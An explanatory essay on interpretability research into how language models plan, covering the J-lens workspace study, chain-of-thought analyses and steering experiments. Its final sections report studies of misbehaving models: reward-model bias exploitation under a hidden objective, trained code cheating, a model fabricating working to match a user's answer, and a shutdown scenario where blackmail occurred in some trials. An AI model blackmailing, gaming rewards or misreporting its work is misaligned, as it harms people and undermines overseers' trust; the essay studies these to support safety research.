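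Another experiment tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. The team built a representation of each hidden step without using the lens. To represent China, for example, they averaged the activations from prompts that imply China in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the hidden steps. They then split each representation into its J-space part, which held roughly 10% to 15% of the variance, and the remainder.

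Across 90 prompts, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. To test whether the remainder worked only because later layers used it to write the concept back into the J-space, the researchers held the relevant J-space values at their levels from a normal run. With this route blocked, swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 6% of trials.

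The J-space can hold several steps of a calculation. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top entry in the lens was 21, then 42 some layers later, and finally the answer, 49. The J-space can also hold a choice of what to do. One prompt gave the model a record of choices between A and B that ended in A, and said that the latest result had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to repeat its choice or switch. The lens showed words like "repeat" after the happy result and "switch" after the sad one. Exchanging them reversed the model's choice in both cases.

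### A rhyme in the same format

The couplet test comes closest to planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the team replaced "fight" with "light" in the model's internal representation, the line ended in "morning light." The swap changed "coming" to "morning" before the model wrote the rhyme, so the planned word affected the word before it as well as the ending. In this example, the representation meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, forward and backward planning.

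The lead-up is only one word long, though, and "morning light" is a common phrase. The researchers also made the swap at every token, whereas the earlier intervention on Claude 3.5 Haiku worked only at the line break. The swap could therefore have taken effect just before "coming", so it doesn't show that the model had been building the line around "fight" from the start. The earlier experiments, in which the whole line changed to suit "green" or "rabbit", are still better evidence of planning several words ahead.

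In the new result, the planned rhyme has the same format as "spider" in the question about legs, and the same kind of edit works on both. This connects a planning task to other kinds of reasoning within one model, which earlier comparisons of circuits in small open models mostly failed to do.

### One swap, many questions

If a representation is shared, circuits that do different tasks should all be able to use it. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts that asked for different facts about France, such as its capital, the language most people speak there and the continent it is on. They then replaced the model's representation of France with its representation of China, in the same way for each prompt. The model answered as if each question had been about China.

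Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company's summary for general readers, argues that the questions share one representation of France because a single edit changed more than one answer. If each question had used its own representation, the edit could have changed only one answer.

The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials (40%) at normal strength and in 101 (53%) at double strength. Results at normal strength varied widely by category. The swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, some with months, few with animals and none of the 48 with number words.

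The swap failed mostly where the original word had been only weakly present in the lens beforehand. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that doesn't match the J-lens vectors for number words. The test therefore strongly supports a shared representation for countries, but only weakly supports one for every concept.

Even for countries, this test requires only a shared input. The circuits that find a country's capital and its language could pass with no heads or neurons in common, as long as both read "France" from the same place.

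### What the model does without the J-space

Some tasks use the same information without going through the J-space. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, then swapped that language for another while the model read the question. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were as follows:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
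| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through (it does) | Yes | Yes |

The overall pattern was the same across eight passages. The lens showed the name of the language about equally often in every task, including those the swap didn't affect. So, as with probes, finding a word with the lens doesn't prove that the model is using it.

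In another test, the model continued passages whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its lines at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters fit on a line. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

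The model can therefore hold the same information in two forms and bring it into the J-space when a question requires it. Gurnee's team conclude that the model uses the J-space for flexible tasks, while dedicated circuits can handle well-practised ones. They warn that a harmful behaviour could therefore bypass the J-space if training had reinforced it often enough.

One experiment tested how much depends on the J-space as a whole by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, over a band of layers. It left in place the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would affect the model's reasoning more than its ability to produce the next word. Removing vectors over the most layers cut accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Most next-word predictions in ordinary text changed much less.

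The team then ran the model on fourteen tasks. Even the heaviest removal had almost no effect on answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, spotting the odd one out, checking grammar or finding an answer in a passage. But the model did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

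Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict whether a new task will need the J-space. Without it, for example, performance held up on multiple-choice factual questions but fell sharply on open trivia questions. We therefore can't assume that every kind of planning needs the J-space.

### How the J-space is wired

The team also checked the model's weights for signs that J-space content reaches many components. They fed single directions into the MLPs and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, the MLPs amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. They gave no such boost to the directions that individual neurons write to.

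Some attention heads seem to specialise in carrying J-space content from one token to another. The researchers scored heads on how strongly and how faithfully they copied J-lens vectors, then switched off the top 1% of heads in the middle layers. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the words at the top of the lens's list stayed there, compared with 86% when random heads were switched off. The model's most likely next word changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Switching off the top-scoring heads also reduced how often the model could report a word the researchers had inserted into its activations, from 54% to 9%.

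These heads are shared in a limited sense, because the same heads copy many different concepts. But copying is a small part of planning. A head that copies "light" to a later token helps the model write text that leads to that word, while another mechanism has to identify "morning" as a good word to put before it.

The J-space also has limited capacity. About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position, but many overlap in meaning. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly the whole category was present after the first few words, including animals it had not yet read.

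Calculation uses more of the J-space's capacity. In one experiment, the model had to copy a sentence while concentrating on a topic and working out a sum. The topic and the answer almost never appeared in the lens at the same token. The answer appeared somewhere in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the sum was the only extra task. If planning also uses J-space capacity, a model might struggle to keep track of a second aim while it plans, at least without writing anything down.

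### Replications and criticism

Alongside the study, Anthropic published three invited responses, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). One is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers repeated some of the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model.

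Nanda finds overwhelming evidence for a "cognitive space" that stores intermediate steps, and says the replication supports the core claims. The detailed results are more mixed. Swaps changed the model's reports in the expected direction, but only weakly. Instructing the model to think about a topic was moderately successful at making that topic appear in the lens, and the tests across languages worked well.

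Results were weaker on the tests closest to planning. On two-step questions, swapping the hidden step had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. If the model represents "Paris" as roughly "France" plus a direction for capital cities, a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne may not require two separate steps. The earlier effect of swapping the hidden step in the Claude models counts against this explanation.

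The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate at all, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes by his team or to a weaker model. The poetry failure is also consistent with studies of smaller Qwen models, which found little preparation for a rhyme and no working planning site at the line break. The evidence that the J-space holds planned rhymes therefore currently comes only from Claude.

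The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, asked in their response whether concepts enter the J-space in an all-or-nothing way. In the brain, they say, a signal near the threshold either spreads widely or dies away. Gurnee's team then added an experiment that blended the input vectors for two countries. Early layers reflected the blend, but from about a third of the way through the model, the activations mostly settled on one country or the other.

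Choosing among plans would require something similar to settling on one reading of an unclear input, and the competing routes in the Sokoban network behave this way. But comparing two plans is much harder.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examine what the lens measures, with experiments on Qwen3-8B. Let y be the average of the model's final vectors from the present token onwards. If the activations h followed a normal distribution, the lens matrix would be exactly the slope of the best straight-line prediction of y from h:

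J_ℓ = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Real activations don't follow a normal distribution, and the layers that process them are not linear. Yan's team found that the resulting errors grow with distance from the output, which may explain why the lens is hard to read in early layers.

They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the effect that the lens averages. Many of these pairs link a token to its own output or a near neighbour's. The others involve a few key tokens that influence many later ones or depend on many earlier ones. So although the formula covers every later position, the lens is weighted towards words the model is about to produce and a few influential tokens, and a plan that affects the text only much later could be hard to see.

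### A shared medium is not yet a shared planner

The third response, by Patrick Butlin and three other researchers who study whether AI systems could be conscious, raises an objection that matters just as much for planning. They distinguish a privileged set of representations from a unified stream. In a stream, common mechanisms would control what enters and how the contents affect the rest of the model, whereas representations in a mere set might work through different mechanisms for different tasks, such as arithmetic and creative writing. Butlin and colleagues think the study gives strong evidence of a set but only suggestive evidence of a stream.

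They add that J-lens vectors may have wide influence partly because the lens picks out directions with large effects on the output. This is a fair criticism of the weight measurements, but it explains less about the language test, in which the same swap completely changed some answers and left others unchanged.

Besides a common format, a common planner would need at least some way to mark one concept as the goal. A concept's presence in the J-space doesn't do this, as another of Gurnee's experiments shows. The model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, and then had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier part of the J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different one. The model had apparently been using the representation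 to avoid the word, so what it does with a concept depends on the task.

A planner also has to work out which steps lead to the goal. The couplet shows that some part of the model does this for "light", but nobody has shown that the same part does it for other goals in other tasks. Removing the J-space makes the model worse at both sonnets and two-step questions, but this can't establish that they share a planner, because the same would happen if two separate planners read their goals from the J-space. For addition, Feucht's team got their evidence from the shared neurons themselves, and there is no such evidence yet for planning.

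Some findings hint that the J-space holds instructions as well as facts. "Switch" and "repeat" are one example. Nanda and his colleagues found another in Qwen, whose vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean". These tokens tended to appear in the lens when the model read an ambiguous sentence. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme.

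If a model can represent "work out the meaning" in the same format as "France", the J-space might help it choose which procedure to run next. That would support the revised form of the risk argument, in which a motive influences whatever selects and orders shared steps. The evidence is preliminary because steering at any single position did not work and removing the tokens had little effect.

A bad motive could affect many tasks at once if it brought a concept into the J-space, and the study reports words related to bad motives there in models deliberately trained to have such motives. But the swaps show only that many circuits will use a substituted country, animal or rhyme, not that a single planner will use a substituted aim.

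### How long a plan the J-space could hold

Most of these tests cover very short inferences, such as one fact leading to another or a rhyme affecting the word before it. Gurnee's team also built the lens from 128-token passages, so the average could not include effects that appear only hundreds of tokens later.

A longer plan would be hard to read anyway, because each J-lens vector stands for one token and many ideas have no single-token name. "Blackmail", for example, appears in the lens only as "black". The team tried to solve this with a "template lens", which finds the direction for a longer word by averaging activations from passages where that word would come next. Using it, they swapped Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also addresses this problem.

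However, a plan also includes how its concepts relate to each other, which the lens may not show. It might show "customer", "discount" and "renew" without revealing whether the model meant to offer a discount so that the customer would renew, or only after the customer had renewed. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the J-space as an unordered collection of concepts, and they suspect that the model may organise these concepts in ways the lens can't detect.

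The design of transformers sets another limit. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the brain can keep a thought active by passing signals around in loops, while a transformer processes each token through a fixed series of layers. The Sokoban network has loops of this kind, which is why it could improve its plan by walking in circles. (Such loops don't rule out the use of the lens, and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) applies it to Mamba models, which carry a recurrent state from token to token.)

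A transformer can partly make up for this, because later tokens can attend to activations from earlier ones. Dehaene and Naccache mention a preliminary test of whether the J-space helps Claude connect information across a gap. The model read sequences in which the first word determined the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. Removing the J-space impaired its predictions when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. This suggests that the J-space helps carry information across longer gaps, which a longer plan would require. However, remembering a word is much easier than planning towards it.

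When deliberation needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. With the most active part of its J-space removed, Sonnet 4.5 did much better on school maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer directly.

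## Planning in written reasoning

Current models do much of their long planning in text. Before it answers, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, in which it can propose an approach, try it and abandon it. A sentence like "I'll convert the number to decimal, then count the bits" describes future steps, and it is part of a plan if the model takes those steps because it wrote the sentence.

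A model's circuits can share a plan much more easily when it is written down. Claude 3.5 Haiku held its planned rhyme in the activations at a line break, where only circuits able to use that representation could benefit from it. The model can read a written plan as ordinary text, whatever the task. Text can also express how the parts of a plan relate to each other. So even a model with separate, narrow circuits for rhymes and articles could plan a trip, a proof and a software project in the same way, by writing down a goal, listing steps and checking its progress.

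The second premise of the risk argument is that one planning mechanism serves many tasks. The model and its written reasoning could then form such a mechanism together, even if no single circuit inside the model does so. This would require that the written plan controls what follows and that the model can plan this way in many kinds of task.

### Which sentences matter

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in a chain of thought affects the rest. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which learned to reason by imitating text from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model, a kind of training called distillation. They chose ten competition maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

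For each sentence S, the team had the model continue 100 times from just after S. They also had it continue 100 times from just before S, so that it wrote some other sentence T instead. They dropped the cases where T meant much the same as S and compared the final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T instead of S) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they differ.

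Sentences in which the model planned, expressed doubt, or went back to check or change something scored higher than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. A cruder test, in which the researchers cut the model off and made it answer at once, gave calculations the most weight. But an earlier plan may already have made a calculation almost inevitable, in which case the cruder test attributes the plan's effect to the calculation.

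One of the problems was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, but the answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point would not have revealed the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

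Bogdan's team also found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, mainly those that state a plan, express doubt or check a result. These "receiver heads" are a possible shared component, because they could retrieve a written plan in any task. But the evidence that reasoning depends on them is modest. Switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads cut accuracy from 64% to 28% when the researchers chose the strongest receiver heads, and to 37% when they mostly chose other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads off, the accuracy gap between the two sets was only about four points. A sentence's position in the text also affects how much attention it gets, which complicates the comparison between types of sentence.

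All of these problems were mathematical. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the attention method to both maths problems and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Many of the influential sentences were again about planning or self-reflection. The finding about sentences therefore extends beyond maths, but different heads may pick them out in different subjects.

### When the text trails behind

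A chain of thought can also continue after the model has settled on its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. On easy questions that mostly required recall, probes could decode the final answer from the activations long before the text revealed it. Stopping the model once the probe was confident cut up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU with similar accuracy, so much of the later text contributed little to accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it cut at most 30%, and the reasoning looked much more genuine. A model can also write reasoning to fit an answer that the user has suggested.

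Backtracking usually seems to reflect real uncertainty rather than being for show, since Boppana's team found it almost exclusively in responses where their probes detected large shifts in the model's belief about the answer. But a model that backtracks often returns to the same answer. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. About 87% of the chains of thought contained only one distinct answer, although the models proposed an answer about eight times on average.

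The two findings are compatible if models often lose confidence in an answer and then regain it. Still, how often a model writes "Wait" is a poor measure of how often it changes its plan.

Language models can also backtrack without writing out their reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through repeated internal steps instead of text. In 32% of cases, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another.

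### An old direction with a new use

If one internal signal controls when a model changes course, it could serve any task in which the model writes out its reasoning. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) showed that adding a direction to distilled models' activations, or subtracting it, could make them backtrack more or less often on 50 new reasoning tasks.

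Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, asked where such a direction comes from. They compared a distilled reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model DeepSeek made it from. The reasoning model answered 300 prompts in ten categories, including basic logic, geometry and probability, and both models then processed the resulting chains of thought. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations at positions about 8 to 13 tokens before a backtracking sentence and subtracted the model's overall average.

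Adding the base model's direction to the reasoning model increased backtracking about as much as adding the reasoning model's own direction. The two directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean identical). But neither made the base model backtrack. The base model already had the representation, and reasoning training apparently taught the model to respond to it by backtracking. The direction also does more than promote the word "wait", since the base model's version had no strong link to that word in the output.

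The direction is only part of the backtracking mechanism, since it is active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward's team suspect that several heuristics work together. They pooled their prompts, so the experiment can't show whether the direction works equally well for every kind of question.

### What reasoning training adds

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether steering could make a base model reason like a model trained to reason. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into 5 to 15 types, such as restating the question or breaking down the problem, and trained a steering vector for each type in the matching base model.

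They then built hybrids in which the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside it. When the two models would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to add. The table shows three hybrids built on the base model Qwen2.5-32B. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH500 contains competition problems.

| Reasoning model | How it learned to reason | GSM8K: base, hybrid, reasoning model | MATH500: base, hybrid, reasoning model |
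|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5%, 95.5%, 97.2% | 61.1%, 81.8%, 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4%, 78.4%, 97.6% | 61.0%, 66.4%, 97.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7%, 77.9%, 97.9% | 60.9%, 66.3%, 98.3% |

For four models trained purely with reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For four distilled models, they closed 11% of the gap. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation also changes the behaviours. The pair that Ward's team studied fits this account, because its hybrid gained almost nothing and steering had failed to make its base model backtrack.

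Simply pushing the base models to work step by step can't explain most of the gain, though it might have helped, since they received only a bare prompt. When the researchers picked the type of vector at random in two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the share of the gap recovered fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

The "when" in the paper's title needs more caution. The hybrid has no separate rule for timing, because it uses the whole reasoning model at every token. Many of the steered behaviours aren't planning. For the Open-Reasoner-Zero hybrid in the table, "Performing Calculations" accounted for 37% of the steered positions on MATH500. The team tested the hybrids only on mathematics and acknowledges that its sentence types lean towards that subject, which makes others hard to test.

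Some of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning can come from better formatting. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked features in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during maths training. The features that grew stronger were mostly in late layers and marked elements such as step breaks, operators and the edges of formulas. Adding these features to the untrained model raised its score from 5% to 19%, mainly because more answers were in the format the grader required. The trained model scored 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, although a further 2,000 training steps did raise it from 30% to 41%.

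Using circuit analysis, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) also finds that the two kinds of training have different effects. It reports that imitation steadily adds specialised attention heads, while reinforcement learning adds relatively few and later drops many of them. The paper found no dedicated "thinking" heads in models whose written reasoning users can switch on and off. This counts against the idea that reasoning mode turns on a separate planning module.

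### Do the directions work outside mathematics?

The best evidence that they do comes from a direction in Qwen3-8B's activations that was found without using any mathematics problems. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. They compared the model's activations before and after the words that satisfied the rule, in a rewrite made after the player had worked it out. The difference gave them the direction, which they interpret as the model's estimate of whether it is on the right track.

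On competition maths, the model backtracked less when steered towards high value and more when steered towards low value. The direction also distinguished correct Python programs from corrupted ones. Steering towards high value during coding produced shorter programs with fewer comments, which is consistent with greater confidence but doesn't show that the model changed its approach.

When Jiang and colleagues trained models to favour a particular word, the value reading along the same direction tended to rise at that word. Telling these models to use the word in variable names then made them explain their code less, but telling them to use other words did not. A preference unrelated to programming could therefore influence a signal that also affects programming. Most of this evidence comes from one model, and the team warns that the direction may include quirks of the guessing game.

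Cheng's team found something similar in larger models. After each proposed answer, they asked the model how confident it was, and they derived a direction from the high- and low-confidence cases. They did this separately for five sets of questions, three on maths, one on science and one on general knowledge. Within each model, the five directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.85. In Olmo 3 32B, the direction from competition maths could raise the probability of a backtracking word by 36 percentage points or lower it by 22, averaged over questions from all five sets.

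Steering towards confidence after an answer appeared partway through a chain of reasoning shortened the rest of the chain by about 1,300 tokens, with little loss of accuracy. But when the researchers applied weaker steering from the start, Olmo's score on competition maths fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, so some of the doubt was evidently useful.

Other transfer results are less specific to planning. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) reports that a vector fitted on maths also improved logic and coding, raising coding scores by 1.5 to 3 points in four small models. *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found transfer the other way, from logic to school maths. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), probes trained to recognise reasoning steps in school maths also worked on MMLU, but the steering result, a gain of 1.8 points,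 is for transfer from one maths set to another.

Steering doesn't always carry over from one subject to another. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) used activations from one model to correct another, and the ranking of models by ease of correction reversed completely between factual questions and arithmetic. These corrections weren't specifically about planning, but they show that the success of steering can depend on how a model organises each subject.

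Training can also transfer between tasks. According to *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), reinforcement learning on maths improved other kinds of reasoning too, while imitation often made models worse at tasks that don't need reasoning. These results are test scores, so they don't show which internal parts the tasks share.

### A general skill or a shared style

These results could mean that reasoning training teaches a general skill of recognising when to plan. The model would keep an estimate of how well its current approach is going and reconsider when that estimate drops. Its next attempt would still depend on its knowledge of the subject. The value direction supports this reading, since it was derived from a word game but also affected backtracking in maths.

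The other reading is that training ties together many separate habits that share a style of writing. A model may have learned separately how to recover from a mistake in algebra and how to fix a faulty loop in code, but write "Wait, let me check" before doing either. A vector that promotes this style would then seem to transfer across tasks, because the model writes in the same style in all of them. Du's formatting features and the many rechecks that leave the answer unchanged both fit this reading.

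Cheng's results count against the strictest version of the task-specific heuristics view. The team built a second direction from the difference between the last proposed answer and earlier ones, and it was clearly tied to backtracking words like "However" and "But". The confidence direction was almost unrelated to this second direction, yet steered backtracking about as well. But the questions all had short answers that a model could propose and recheck in much the same way, so the tests can't show that the signal would work in, say, a negotiation.

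A better test would use tasks in which changing course doesn't involve any particular wording. *BODHI* (2026) uses one such task, measuring the probability that a model reverses its last move at a dead end in a maze. In SmolLM3-3B, this was 17% after reinforcement learning and 6% after distillation. In Qwen3-8B, the corresponding figures were 15% and under 1%.

Researchers could find a backtracking direction using maths problems, remove it from the model and test the model on the same mazes. If the model reversed less often at dead ends but moved normally elsewhere, the maths direction would be part of a general skill. If the model only stopped writing "Wait" in its maths solutions, the shared-style reading would be much more plausible. Nobody has yet reported this test. Even a positive result would show only that the model has a general signal for when to change its plan. The model could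 still rely on separate habits for each subject to work out a better plan.

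## Whether a motive can direct the planning machinery

A planner that served every task would still be harmless without a harmful goal, so the risk argument also depends on its last two premises. These are that the planning mechanism plans for any goal it receives and that a bad motive can supply the goal.

The customer-service model discussed earlier has a slight tendency to keep people talking. For this tendency to direct a plan, it would have to be active while the model was, say, handling a refund. The model would also have to encode it in a form that the planning process reads, and that process would have to use a longer conversation as its goal and work out steps towards it.

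A motive that is an input to the planning process, but not one of its goals, could still affect a choice, as Leela's caution does. But it couldn't direct the model's planning toward finding new ways to prolong the conversation.

Earlier experiments mostly tested whether a planner would work toward a new goal that the researcher supplied in place of a motive. Lindsey's team injected the word "green" into Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the model wrote a line that led up to it. Bush's team imposed new routes on a Sokoban network without changing its objective. In two other cases from the Haiku study, the goal came from the prompt or from training rather than from an injection.

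### Working backward from a suggested answer

In one prompt, the user asked Haiku for a calculation that required multiplying cos(23423) by 5, and mentioned getting 4 by hand. Haiku can't work out that cosine directly, but it wrote out its working, gave the cosine as 0.8 and so arrived at 4.

In the attribution graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the 5 activate features for dividing 4 by 5, which promote the digit 8. Haiku had in effect solved 5x = 4 and presented x as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed any group of features in this chain, the later groups weakened. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" also moved the answer away from 0.8.

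The team then varied the user's suggestion, and Haiku's working consistently ended at the new number. For comparison, they used a problem that required the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can find. The graph for this problem showed a real calculation, and wrong suggestions caused some second-guessing but never changed the result. When Haiku had to find the difficult cosine without a suggestion, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph for this case showed no calculation, so Haiku was probably guessing.

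Working back from 4 to 0.8 counts as planning in the sense used here, because a representation of the final answer determines an earlier step that leads to it. It also supports the third premise within a narrow range, since the same procedure worked with whichever number the user supplied. But the plan has only one step, which a single division is enough to find.

The number 4 is a goal, though, not a motive, and the graph doesn't show why Haiku aimed for the user's answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features related to sycophancy or to using hints may be involved, but their method can't trace why attention heads attended to the hint. Haiku may instead have learned a habit, from worked solutions in its training text, of fitting the working to an answer already given. This case therefore provides little evidence about the fourth premise.

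### A hidden objective in every conversation

The other case starts from a known motive. During training, developers often use a reward model, a separate network that scores responses in place of a human judge. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents about a fictional study of biases in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained it directly to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

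The model also began to exploit biases that the team had left out of this direct training, and even new ones introduced in a prompt. It seemed to have learned a general strategy of seeking high scores from reward models.

Lindsey's team trained a transcoder on this model and found a feature for the biases described in the fictional study. In ordinary text, the feature was active almost only in discussions of the study or its biases. But when the researchers formatted each of 100 short questions and statements as a conversation between a human and an assistant, the feature was active in all 100. Without that formatting, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five related features showed a similar contrast, although one of them was active in only 19% of the conversations. Training had apparently linked the biases to the Assistant, the character the model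 plays when it answers users.

The researchers then suppressed these features and measured the effect on several behaviours:

| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Normal result | With the bias features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a poem with a rhyme about the poem | No | About 48% | About 12% |
| Following a list of law schools with advice to call 9-1-1 if the user sees a crime | No | 42% | 6% |
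| Following the same list with encouragement to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| Naming the best ingredient for soup | Yes | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

In the poem graph, the bias features and poetry features together activate features for adding something to a finished text, and the model begins "And now, a rhyme". In the law-school graph, the bias features and law features together promote openings such as "remember" and "by the way", along with features for contacting the authorities and for voting.

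This is the best evidence in these studies for part of the fourth premise. The motive is active in every conversation tested, and circuits for poetry, law and cooking all take it as input. Suppressing features that are always active might disturb the Assistant's answers in general, but the graphs connect these features to the specific behaviours that disappeared.

The evidence does not show the motive directing a plan. The graphs show why the model starts an extra verse or a piece of advice, but not that it represents the finished verse and chooses words to reach it. A rule such as "after a poem, add a verse about the poem" would produce the same result. The model didn't learn this rule by trial and error, because Marks's team never rewarded it for writing those verses. It had read that reward models score such verses highly, and only had to apply that description.

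The chocolate graph suggests that repeated training can also make the motive less necessary. The path from the bias features to "chocolate" is weak, and the paths from features for ordinary cooking, such as herbs, are stronger. The model had apparently learned both its general strategy and a habit of recommending chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer in this example, but a stronger habit could remain after the motive that produced it is removed.

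A stronger test could use a couplet whose first line leads the model to plan a second line ending in "chocolate". Researchers could then suppress only the bias features at the line break. If this changed the whole second line, and not just its last word, the motive would have supplied the goal of a plan several words long.

### Bad motives in the J-space

If a motive reaches a planning process in newer Claude models, the J-space is a likely route, because it holds concepts that many circuits can read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the J-lens on two models with trained-in bad behaviour to list the words their activations were ready to produce.

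In the model that exploits biases in reward models, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They appeared most often on prompts related to one of the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective.

The other model came from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who had trained it on documents about cheating in programming tasks and then on real tasks where it learned to cheat. It then also misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. Gurnee's team asked it for a program that checks credit-card numbers, with no test to cheat on, and supplied "I" as the first word of its answer. At that word the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", whereas for a comparison model it showed "code" and "request". Such words appeared after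 training on the documents alone, became more common when the model learned to cheat, and became less common after safety training but did not disappear.

These words show that something related to the bad behaviour was active in a form that other circuits could read, but not that any circuit used it. In the earlier language experiments, the lens showed the name of a language as often in tasks where swapping it had no effect as in tasks where it did.

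Another experiment shows more directly that a preference can be present without controlling what the model writes next. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its answer, choosing the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model argued for that option in 88% of cases and never switched back to its own choice.

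In a test of whether Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone, the model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down that day and was having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. Just before the model began to answer, the lens showed words including "leverage", "threatening" and "solution".

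These look like parts of a plan, but the model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials. The lens had also shown "fake" and "fictional". When the team removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of trials in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. In most of the others, it declined on ethical grounds.

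Changing the J-space therefore affected whether the model pursued a harmful plan. However, the researchers removed a reason for restraint but did not remove "survival" or "leverage", so the experiment doesn't show that either concept supplied the goal. The model also reasoned in writing before it acted, so it may have worked out most of the plan there.

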